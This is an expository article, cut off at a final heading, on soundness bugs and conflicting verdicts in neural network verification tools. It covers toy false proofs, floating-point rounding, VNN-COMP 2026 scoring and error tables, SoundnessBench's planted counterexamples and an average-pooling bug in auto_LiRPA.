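# Soundness bugs and conflicting verdicts in the formal verification tools used to certify learned systems

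## What the tools claim and how a claim can be wrong

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually produced by a program, to establish that a system behaves as intended on every input it could receive. Testing checks only the inputs someone thought to try. A neural network that labels ten thousand test pictures correctly may still mislabel a picture that differs from one of them by a few shades of grey, and more testing cannot rule this out. Engineers who want to put a trained network into an aircraft or a car have therefore turned to verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a property holds for every input in a given set.

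A verifier is software that people write under time pressure. Like other programs, it rounds numbers, and it often relies on other software for part of its work. As a result, it sometimes reports a proof of something false.

### The verification problem

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) states the verification problem as whether h(x) > 0 for every x in C, the set of permitted inputs. The function h runs x through the network and turns the outputs into a single number that is positive exactly when the outputs are acceptable. For a road-sign classifier, C might contain every image made by changing each pixel in one photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount. Then h(x) is the network's score for "stop sign" minus the highest score of any other class. If h is positive throughout C, the network labels every image in C a stop sign.

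Most tools instead search C for a counterexample, an input with h(x) ≤ 0. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that one exists. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often find this confusing because the negative word is the favorable result. In the field's annual competition, each specification likewise describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool may also run out of time or return "unknown".

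A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both terms by the tool's answers alone. Under such a definition, either one is easy to achieve without the other, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete.

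A false proof is a report that a property holds when it does not, usually a wrong "unsat". A false alarm is a report of a violation when the property holds, usually a wrong "sat". Only false proofs violate soundness as the term is used here.

### Three kinds of tool

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may involve numbers, bit vectors and similar data. One component searches for combinations of conditions that would satisfy the formula's "and"s and "or"s, and another, specialised in arithmetic for instance, checks whether each combination is consistent. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train one network as a controller that steers a physical system back to rest, and a second network, V, as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive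 everywhere except at rest and falls along every trajectory, which forces the system to settle. They use an SMT solver to check whether the domain contains a state where V is not positive or does not fall. A result of "unsat" means that no such state exists, which certifies stability there. Close to the resting point the solver is too conservative to finish, so they exclude a small ball around it and prove that part by separate algebra.

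A probabilistic model checker computes the probability or expected cost of an event in a model with random transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, builds on the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the next state after each action. A policy chooses the actions, which leaves only the transitions random, and the checker then solves a set of equations for, say, the probability of a collision, up to some numerical precision. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), two large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers, and Storm checked the networks. All 18 reached the best probability that any policy could. In a separate experiment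 with a fuel-reserve requirement, one round of repairs raised a network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. Storm's result showed the violation, and one more round of repairs fixed it.

A model checker certifies only the stated property. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used five small language models as policies in Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. Four of them had a 0.96 to 0.98 probability of falling into the water, compared with 0.18 for a network trained on the task. The fifth had a probability of 0, but its policy could reach only four states. The shortest route to the goal crosses seven cells, so the policy avoided the water but could not reach the goal.

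A neural network verifier exploits the structure of functions built from layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step. The most common step is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended an SMT solver to handle ReLUs and applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Among other properties, they proved that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, runs on graphics processors and accepts convolutional networks and transformers.

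### A small proof, and a false one

The example network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It computes the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. The property to verify is f(x) < 1.5, which in the standard form is h(x) = 1.5 − f(x) > 0.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits between which a network's values must lie. Its simplest version keeps one interval per neuron:

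- x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
- The sum lies in [0, 2].

So f is at most 2. This bound is correct but doesn't help, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is loose because it treats the two neurons as independent. Both could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that the neurons depend on the same x.

Branch and bound splits a problem into smaller cases until the bounds decide each one. Here the split is at 0. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so f is at most 1. On [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so f is again at most 1. Since f stays below 1.5 on both halves, no counterexample exists and the verifier returns "unsat".

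Interval bounds alone are sound but not complete, as the failed first attempt shows. Splitting the problem into cases fixes this but takes more computation. Larger tools often split on a neuron, with one case where its ReLU passes the value through and one where it returns zero, so n neurons can produce 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so we shouldn't expect any method to be fast on every instance. Practical tools limit the number of cases with tighter bounds, such as sloping lines above and below each neuron's value instead of flat limits. Some pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 records which case applies.

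Correct code finds the upper limit of w·x, for x between l and u, by multiplying w by u if w is positive and by l if w is negative. Suppose a bug makes the code multiply by u in both cases. For −x on [−1, 1], it then computes an upper limit of −1 × 1 = −1. Since ReLU(−1) is 0, the code gives 0 as the upper limit of ReLU(−x) and reports ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.5 as proved. This is false, because ReLU(−x) is 1 at x = −1.

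If the same mistake also affects the lower limit, the interval runs from 1 down to −1, and a check that no lower limit exceeds its upper limit would catch it. If the lower limit is right, the interval shrinks to the single point −1 and looks ordinary. Test cases with only positive weights never trigger the bug. Worse, the bug can look like an improvement, because the overly tight bounds let the tool prove more properties with fewer splits.

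### Why false proofs are harder to catch

Suppose a different faulty tool treats the loose bound of 2 as a value the network reaches, and answers "sat" for the property f(x) < 1.5. It must supply an input that supposedly violates the property. Anyone can run the network on that input, see that the output is at most 1, and reject the claim. This check takes one evaluation and requires no knowledge of how the tool works, and the competition relies on it. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and they re-run its input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks.

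An "unsat" verdict means that the tool found the property to hold for every input in C, but a bare verdict includes no record of the search behind it. A counterexample would refute the claim. In the toy case, random sampling would quickly find one, because a quarter of the interval violates the supposed limit of 0.5. For an image with thousands of pixel values, where the violations may occupy only a small corner of C, failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the claim is true. Some tools can produce a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate program can check, but many verdicts come without one.

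A false proof can also do more harm than a false alarm, which wastes a few hours of an engineer's time. Engineers who rely on a false proof may put a defective controller into service with a guarantee that it doesn't meet.

Probabilistic model checkers are a partial exception, because their typical error is a wrong number. Simulation can expose a large error. If Storm had reported a 0.18 probability of falling into the water for a policy that falls in 96 times in 100, a few dozen runs would have revealed the mistake. But no practical number of runs would reveal that a failure probability reported as one in a billion is really one in a million, and safety requirements often concern events that rare.

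### Rounding

Both networks and verifiers normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216) but only the even ones just above that. The number 2^24 + 1 is halfway between two representable numbers, and the default rule rounds it down to 2^24.

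Working from left to right in single precision, therefore:

- 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0.
- 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1.

The sums differ only in the order of their terms. Szász and colleagues also use the first sum to show the effect of precision. In double precision, which has 53 significant bits, it gives the correct answer of 1, but the same error returns once the numbers reach 2^53.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. Every neuron in a network computes a sum, often of hundreds of terms, so its value depends on the order in which the machine adds them. The difference is usually tiny, but it matters when h(x) is close to zero or when someone has built the network to make it matter.

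A carefully written verifier rounds its own calculations outwards, lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the interval still contains the exact result. That result is for the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs on the aircraft computes a slightly different function. Anyone who calls a verifier sound therefore needs to specify which of the two functions they mean.

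### Where error enters

The first possible error is in the specification. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that users must negate the desired property by hand before a tool accepts it. For example, a digit classifier is robust around a picture of a 7 if no other digit ever scores as high. The negation joins nine conditions with "or": 0 scores at least as high as 7, or 1 does, and so on. If the user writes "and" by mistake, the tool searches for an input on which every other digit scores at least as high as 7. It will almost certainly return "unsat", which is the correct answer to a query the user did not intend. Contradictory limits on the input cause a similar problem, because they make the input set C empty, and an empty set contains no counterexample to any property.

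The tool must then read its input files, usually a network in the ONNX format and a property in the VNN-LIB format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar or defined meaning, and that tools implemented mutually incompatible variants. Two verifiers could receive the same file and solve different problems. The new version has a grammar, a type system and a formal meaning, which its designers checked for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX still has no formal meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation defines convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence: the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output".

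An algorithm can be unsound even when it is implemented correctly. For example, if a method encloses a curved function between two straight lines but one line crosses the curve, any bound that relies on those lines may be wrong. More often, the error is in the implementation. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) describes verification techniques as typically sound in theory and attributes incorrect results to implementation bugs. Cordeiro and colleagues say such bugs keep appearing partly because developers tend to write a separate hard-coded module for each type of layer or non-linear step, and these modules are long, repetitive and nearly alike. Writing code this way makes mistakes like the forgotten negative weight above more likely.

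Many verifiers also rely on an external solver, and a bug in the solver or a mistake in how the verifier uses it can make the verdict wrong. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a benchmark of image-recognition transformers. Zhou and colleagues trace this unsound result to the way Marabou used an external solver.

Tolerance, like rounding, can change a tool's verdict. It is the amount by which a constraint can be violated and still count as satisfied. The earlier network that computes the absolute value has the property f(x) < 1.00005 on [−1, 1], since its output there never exceeds 1. A counterexample would need an output of at least 1.00005, but a tool with a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts x = 1 as a counterexample because its output is only 0.00005 too low. A tool that solves the original problem will therefore disagree with one that solves the relaxed problem,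 even though neither has a bug.

The last factor is the deployment environment: the hardware, libraries, number format and order of operations with which a network actually runs. A verifier normally has no information about any of these. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that common exchange formats hide the number types and numerical optimisations of the finished system. Cordeiro and colleagues give examples of the hidden details. Parallel processors add terms in varying order, runtime software merges layers to save time, and some libraries choose between several convolution algorithms at run time. VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the gap visible by requiring anyone who wants the tool to treat the network as a function on real numbers to declare the type "real". Roy and colleagues describe this declaration as explicit permission for a potentially unsound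 analysis.

### Comparing tools with one another

Verifiers can go wrong in many ways, and few of their verdicts can be checked directly, so developers borrowed differential testing from software testing. This method runs several tools on the same input and treats disagreement as evidence of a bug. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) applies it to neural network verifiers because no correct answers were available to compare against. It starts from a seed network and a seed specification, works through a growing pool of test cases, and records a bug whenever a verifier crashes or gives an answer inconsistent with the others'.

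Elsaleh and Katz describe how to find the faulty tool when one verifier answers "sat" and another answers "unsat". The "sat" answer comes with an input, and running the network on it shows whether it violates the property. If it does, the verifier that answered "unsat" is faulty; otherwise, the one that answered "sat" is.

A bad counterexample shows that the tool that produced it is wrong, but it doesn't show that the other tool is right that the property holds. Some other input may still violate the property, in which case the first tool reported the wrong input and the second gave the wrong verdict. Elsaleh and Katz use the second tool as a reference while they shrink the network that triggers the bug. They acknowledge that the reference tool may start to err on a smaller network, and their remedy is to use several reference tools and require them to agree.

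Differential testing, which compares the tools' verdicts, cannot detect an error when every tool gives the same wrong answer. This can happen because the tools are not independent. Developers take bounding formulas from the same papers, and three of the entrants in the 2026 competition list the same commercial optimiser, Gurobi, among their licences, one of them as an option. The tools can also share assumptions. For example, if they all treat the network as a function on real numbers, they can all return "unsat" even though the floating-point version violates the property.

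Comparison also fails when only one tool gets an answer. Zhou and colleagues stress the case where one verifier reports a proof, the others run out of time, and nobody can find a counterexample. The report might be a real advance or a bug, and an outside observer can't tell which. This happens most on the hardest problems, where a new tool's developers benefit most if its results are believed. Distinguishing an advance from a bug requires a test instance with a known ground truth, a correct answer that does not come from any verifier.

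## Conflicting verdicts in the neural network verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run annually since 2020 to compare the speed and scale of verification tools. Because every tool gets the same problems, the competition also shows where the tools contradict one another, which makes it close to public differential testing.

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example robustness around 100 pictures for one classifier. Researchers propose the benchmarks, and the entrants vote on which ones count towards the main ranking, called the regular track. The organisers run the tools themselves on Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,618 instances, 3,373 of them in the regular track. Six of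 the nine people who signed the 2026 report also entered a tool, so the organisers are partly judging their own work, although public scripts compute the scores.

### What an answer is worth

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and scores 0 for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". These rules are the same in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 report.

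Suppose a tool has an answer that is right with probability p. Giving it earns, on average,

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150 points.

This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%. One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones.

In 2026, two tools had error rates on either side of the break-even point on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers. The tool nnenum gave 841 right answers and 54 wrong ones, an error rate of 6.0%, and scored 310 points. NeuralSAT gave more right answers, 963, but also 86 wrong ones, an error rate of 8.2%, and scored −3,270 points.

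The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and set negative totals to 0. A tool already below zero on a benchmark therefore loses nothing by making more mistakes there, and a tool that can't solve any of the benchmark's instances can guess without lowering its score.

The 93.75% figure also assumes that the organisers catch every wrong answer. They do catch a wrong "sat", because the burden of proof is on the tool that claims a violation and they re-run its input. A wrong "unsat" costs points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and otherwise it earns 10 points like a real proof. If q is the chance that someone produces one, the average gain from answering "unsat" is

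10p + (1 − p)(10(1 − q) − 150q) = 10 − 160q(1 − p).

With q = 1, the threshold is the same as before. With q = 1/4, answering raises the expected score at any confidence above 75%. With q below 1/16, it does so at any confidence. So the penalty discourages false proofs least on hard instances, where rivals are unlikely to find the counterexample.

### Perfect scores on a transformer benchmark

The perfect result that Marabou reported in 2023, which Zhou and colleagues found unsound, was on a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and weigh the patches against one another. The α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark from two small transformers. For each image, a tool must determine whether the network's label stays the same when every pixel value can change by up to 1/255. To keep the instances interesting, the team discarded images for which a strong attack found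 a counterexample and images that basic bound propagation could already prove, keeping 100 per network. The remaining instances are hard to prove and have no easily found counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answers "unsat" is rarely contradicted. This helps explain why the competition could not settle whether Marabou's result was sound. According to the benchmark's description in the 2026 report, this version may not reveal soundness problems.

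The benchmark was still in the regular track in 2026, and again one tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 123, vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. Ladner and colleagues do not call ACT's result wrong, and it may be a real advance. But ACT was not especially strong on other image networks. It proved 35 instances on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and 2 on a set of plain image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 25.

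As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values fall within its computed bounds. A value outside them exposes a bug. The check is good at catching wrong bounds that exclude values the network often takes, but it often misses those that exclude only rare values.

The doubt also affects the other tools' scores, because scores on the benchmark were scaled to ACT's 2,000 points. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 for its 123 proofs and would have scored 100 without ACT. Removing ACT would not have changed the order of the top tools.

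### Counterexamples that almost work

Before 2026 the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated a constraint by no more than a small fixed tolerance. Raising the tolerance from zero to one millionth increases the total number of incorrect results reported for 2025 from 62 to 495, with no change in the tools' answers. With zero tolerance, SobolBox had 55 incorrect results, NeuralSAT 5 and CORA 2. With the higher tolerance, SobolBox had 437, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT 2.

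A tolerance can make a true property look violated, as with the absolute-value network earlier, and the scoring can then count several correct proofs as errors. Suppose that a property holds by less than one millionth and that one tool submits a borderline input as a counterexample. With zero tolerance, the organisers reject the input and the tool loses 150 points. With a tolerance of one millionth, they accept it, and every tool that correctly answered "unsat" is marked wrong.

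Scoring choices can also change the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues considered an alternative scoring scheme for 2025 that would swap NNV and nnenum, which placed fifth and sixth in the official table.

Differences in hardware can also change the result for these borderline inputs. A tool may find its counterexample on a graphics processor, which rounds differently from the processor the organisers use to re-run the input. If the output crosses the limit by less than the rounding difference, the input violates the property on the tool's machine but satisfies it on the organisers', so the counterexample fails their check.

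For 2026 the organisers rewrote the validation rules:

- The input must satisfy the original specification exactly.
- The organisers run it in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor and ignore any output value that the tool supplied.
- If the resulting output also meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "unsat" lose points.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. It earns the full 10 points but cannot be used against anyone else's "unsat".

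This protects correct proofs from borderline inputs, but it also allows two contradictory answers to earn full points. That seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 + 17 is 51, at least one instance counts as both proved and violated, yet none of the three tools lost any points on the benchmark, probably because of the separate class.

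Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules don't remove the underlying problem. ONNX Runtime also rounds, while many verifiers reason about the network as a function on real numbers. An input very close to the limit can therefore pass the exact check and discredit a proof that is correct for the real-valued function. The fixed software makes the decision repeatable, but the processor still depends on which type of Amazon machine the tool's team chose.

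### Different readings of one property

Some disagreements come from the loosely defined first version of VNN-LIB, which left every team to write its own parser.

The old format also led benchmark proposers to put parts of the property into the network. It had no sines or cosines, so the network in a power-grid benchmark includes the physical constraints as extra operations. The network in an aircraft-taxiing benchmark has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output, because the format made it hard to state a property relating the two. A mistake in such an addition would change what every tool proves, so comparing the tools would not reveal it.

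Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, comes with ready-made parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. The 2026 competition supplied every regular benchmark in both versions, and tools fell back to the old one when they met a construct they did not support. SobolBox read only version 1.0. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, used its own parser, which did not support strict inequalities. The choice between > and ≥ matters when two scores can tie, because a tie is a counterexample under only one of them. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

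### The errors of 2026

A table by Ladner and colleagues lists eight tools with incorrect results in the regular track and gives the number of instances each tool solved.

| Tool | Incorrect | Solved | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
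| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | an image generator |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v and vibecheck have none. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU are benchmarks whose designers planted or computed the answers in advance.

The organisers label the middle column "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, so it does not count only false proofs. A tool that correctly reports a violation but supplies no valid input to show it loses the same 150 points as a tool that reports a false proof. The report's tables mark each penalty without giving the verdict that led to it, but they contain enough information to narrow down the possible verdicts.

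Most of Agate's errors came from invalid counterexamples. Shriver blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission. This fits the results, since Agate got credit for no violations on any benchmark. On safeNLP, it had 661 errors, and 662 of the instances have a violation. But the bug doesn't obviously explain all of the errors. On three benchmarks, Agate had more errors than there were instances that α,β-CROWN had not proved, so at least 14 of its errors were on properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. Answering "unsat" on those would have earned points, so Agate must have claimed violations that probably do not exist.

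ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, are false alarms. No tool produced a valid counterexample for those instances, and several tools proved them. The shifted-digits benchmark has 64 instances that hold and 8 that do not. ACT proved all 64 and found one violation, so its seven errors there are on the remaining violations. In each case, ACT either reported a false proof or reported the violation with a bad counterexample.

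The same arithmetic works for NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 instances that hold, so at most 28 of the errors can be on those instances, and at least 58 are on instances with a real violation. The latter could be false proofs, bad counterexamples or a mixture. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" each time it was wrong, its score would have risen from 1,725.5 to about 1,866, and it would have overtaken PyRAT for third place.

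The totals do not show whether nnenum's errors on safeNLP were on instances with real violations. Its one error on ACAS Xu was on such an instance. CORA proved all 50 of the SAT ReLU instances that hold, so its single error must also have been on an instance with a real violation.

Outside Agate, then, the table contains 180 errors, of which at most 177 can be false proofs. The true number could be much lower.

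SobolBox's "unsat" was never meant to be a proof. The tool evaluates the network at many well-spread inputs, then runs a local search from the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If the range between them contains no violation, it answers "unsat". This range can be too narrow, because the network may produce a higher or lower output at an input the search never tried. The tool's own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

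The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs. All but one were on networks with five inputs or fewer, where a few thousand samples cover the space fairly well. On ACAS Xu, it claimed 115 proofs without an error. Its two errors in 2026 were on instances with a real violation and, given how the tool works, were probably false proofs. A tool can therefore have a low error count on these benchmarks without proving anything.

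NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results tables do not distinguish its answers from the others.

### Why the count misses false proofs

The tools probably produced more false proofs than the competition caught, because it treats an undisputed "unsat" as correct. The totals in the table also include false alarms and bad counterexamples, so they are neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of false proofs.

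No tool produced an accepted counterexample on four of the regular benchmarks: the vision transformers, an object detector, the large image network VGG-16, and a set of networks for databases and video streaming. Together they have 484 instances, about a seventh of the regular track. Under the rules, a tool could not have lost points for a false proof on any of these instances. They account for 401 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs and 200 of ACT's 799.

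A program that ignored its input and always printed "unsat" would have scored 100 on each of these four benchmarks. It would also have scored about 73 on the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, where only one of 60 instances has a violation, about 4 on a benchmark of indoor scenes, and 0 on the rest because of penalties. Its total of about 477 would have put it above SobolBox and Agate and just below nnenum, which scored 489.3. The organisers would surely notice and reject such an entry, but the scoring rules alone would not exclude it.

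The problem is less severe elsewhere but still present. In a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to settle some instances, two of which took it 298 and 481 seconds. If one of those proofs is false, none of the other twelve tools found the counterexample. The new tolerance class can also let errors go undetected, because a borderline counterexample no longer counts against an "unsat" verdict even when the verdict is wrong.

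Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by including instances with known counterexamples, which can expose unsound tools. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept some of these instances, around 18%, when it prepared the CIFAR-100 benchmark. The organisers' ideas for future editions include more rigorous soundness evaluation, and in the longer term they want tools to provide a checkable proof with every "unsat".

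ARCH-COMP, a sister competition to VNN-COMP, compares tools for systems that change continuously over time, and one of its categories is for physical systems with neural network controllers. VNN-COMP covers one pass through a network, whereas this category covers the whole loop, in which the controller's output changes the system's state and the new state becomes the next input. Sasaki et al., in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, describe the two events as complementary. They say the choice of benchmarks involved compromises that may favour some tools, and they offer public code as a further reason to trust the results. Public code lets others repeat a run, but a tool with a soundness bug will produce the same false proof again.

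### A verifier written with Claude Code

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University took second place in 2026 with vibecheck, which they describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code at their direction. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines several established methods, including bound propagation and MILP, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". It scored 2,278.6 in the regular track, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, solved 3,108 instances and had no incorrect results.

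The same laboratory's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 errors. Bak is also one of the competition's two general chairs, according to VNN-COMP's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*.

The clean record is good evidence for the 1,161 violations that vibecheck reported, because the organisers re-ran those inputs. It is weaker evidence for the tool's 1,947 proofs. An error in 375 of them could not have shown up, because they belong to the four benchmarks without any accepted counterexample. On many of the others, rival tools had a real chance to report a counterexample and did not. For example, vibecheck and four other tools each proved exactly 139 of the ACAS Xu instances. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the tools were independent, but vibecheck tightens its bounds with an α-CROWN-style method and, like α,β-CROWN, relies on Gurobi.

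The way such tools are developed may also leave them with fewer detected errors. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and the results of earlier competitions are public. Anyone building a new verifier can compare its answers with the old ones and fix any disagreements. That removes errors that other tools can expose, but not a false proof on an instance that no other tool has solved. Human programmers can do this too, but a coding agent can go through many more rounds of correction in two months.

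## Test networks whose correct answer is known in advance

Researchers can catch a false proof that no other tool can expose by building the network and the property together, so that they know the right answer in advance. They can train a network to violate the property at an input they choose, or derive its weights from a formula so that the answer follows from logic or algebra. A verifier that gives the opposite answer is wrong, even if every other tool agrees with it.

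### Hiding a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench from small two-class classifiers. Each classifier starts with 20 random inputs with random labels. Each input has a box around it containing every point that differs from it by at most ε in each coordinate, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the boxes, they choose a counterexample near a corner by shifting every coordinate by at least 98% of ε. The network should label that point wrongly and the rest of the box correctly. The other ten boxes have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every right answer is "sat".

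Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, a search that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that lowers h(x). If the attack finds the planted counterexample, the tool returns "sat" and its proof code never runs. The counterexample therefore has to be hard for the attack to find, so the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) has two parts.

The first part creates the counterexamples. For each planted point it adds

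max(0, score of the right label − score of the wrong label + 0.01),

which falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. An ordinary classification loss would keep widening the lead, and a large lead makes the point easier for attacks to find. On four test configurations, an average of at most 1.2 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden without this margin, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.

The second part of the loss removes all other counterexamples. In each of 5,000 training rounds, an attack searches all 20 boxes for mislabelled inputs, and training corrects the network on them. But correcting the newest inputs can undo earlier corrections, because the first part of the loss works against these corrections. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only those from the latest round or the last ten, no counterexample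 stayed hidden in any run.

Finally, they attack each trained network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a set of attack methods. They discard any planted instance in which an attack succeeds. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remain, across 26 models with nine architectures. In the two models they examine more closely, changing each coordinate by an average of 0.00026 and 0.00073, respectively, is enough to restore the right label.

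### False proofs in three tools

Zhou and colleagues gave each tool 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits on neurons and one that splits the input box, and included the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. The table below shows their reported percentages as counts.

| Model | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 (both modes) |
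| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 1 channel | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9 (neurons) or 6 (inputs); NeuralSAT 9 or 3 |
| Tanh, 3 channels | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 |
| Transformer, 1 channel | 10 | Marabou 2023: 9 |
| Transformer, 3 channels | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 |

The published 100% in the first row is based on a single instance. A third average-pooling model had ten hidden counterexamples and no false proofs.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but on the average-pooling models they failed to prove any of the ordinary instances. On the Tanh and transformer models, Marabou 2023 was the only tool that proved anything. A tool can't produce a false proof if it never completes one, so the clean records on these architectures are weak evidence of soundness. The results on the other 18 models are better evidence, because the tools proved ordinary instances there without falsely proving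 any of the 148 with hidden counterexamples.

Marabou 2023 also reported proofs for all 20 ordinary transformer instances, much as it had for the competition's transformer benchmark. Its developers suspect that its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine causes the problem, but nobody has established the exact cause. The 2024 version does not support transformers.

### The average-pooling bug

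An average-pooling layer slides a window along its input and outputs the average at each stop. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is the distance it moves between stops. On the row (0, 0, 1, 1) with a kernel size of 2:

- With stride 1, the windows are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1.
- With stride 2, the windows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the outputs are 0 and 1.

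If the network uses stride 1 but the verifier analyzes it with stride 2, the verifier could report a proof that no output lies strictly between 0 and 1, although the real layer outputs 0.5.

The library auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had a bug of this kind. It treated the stride of an average-pooling layer as equal to the kernel size. The two are equal in many networks, and tests on those networks can't reveal the error. They differ in the SoundnessBench networks, where the library returned unsound bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and the fix went into both verifiers.

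α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different universities and search in different ways, yet in neuron-splitting mode they agreed on all ten false proofs. Anyone comparing only these two tools would have taken the agreement as confirmation. A comparison with Marabou might have exposed the bug, since the averages imply that Marabou found every counterexample on one of the average-pooling models, but they don't show which one. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, also builds on auto_LiRPA.

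### How large a bug has to be

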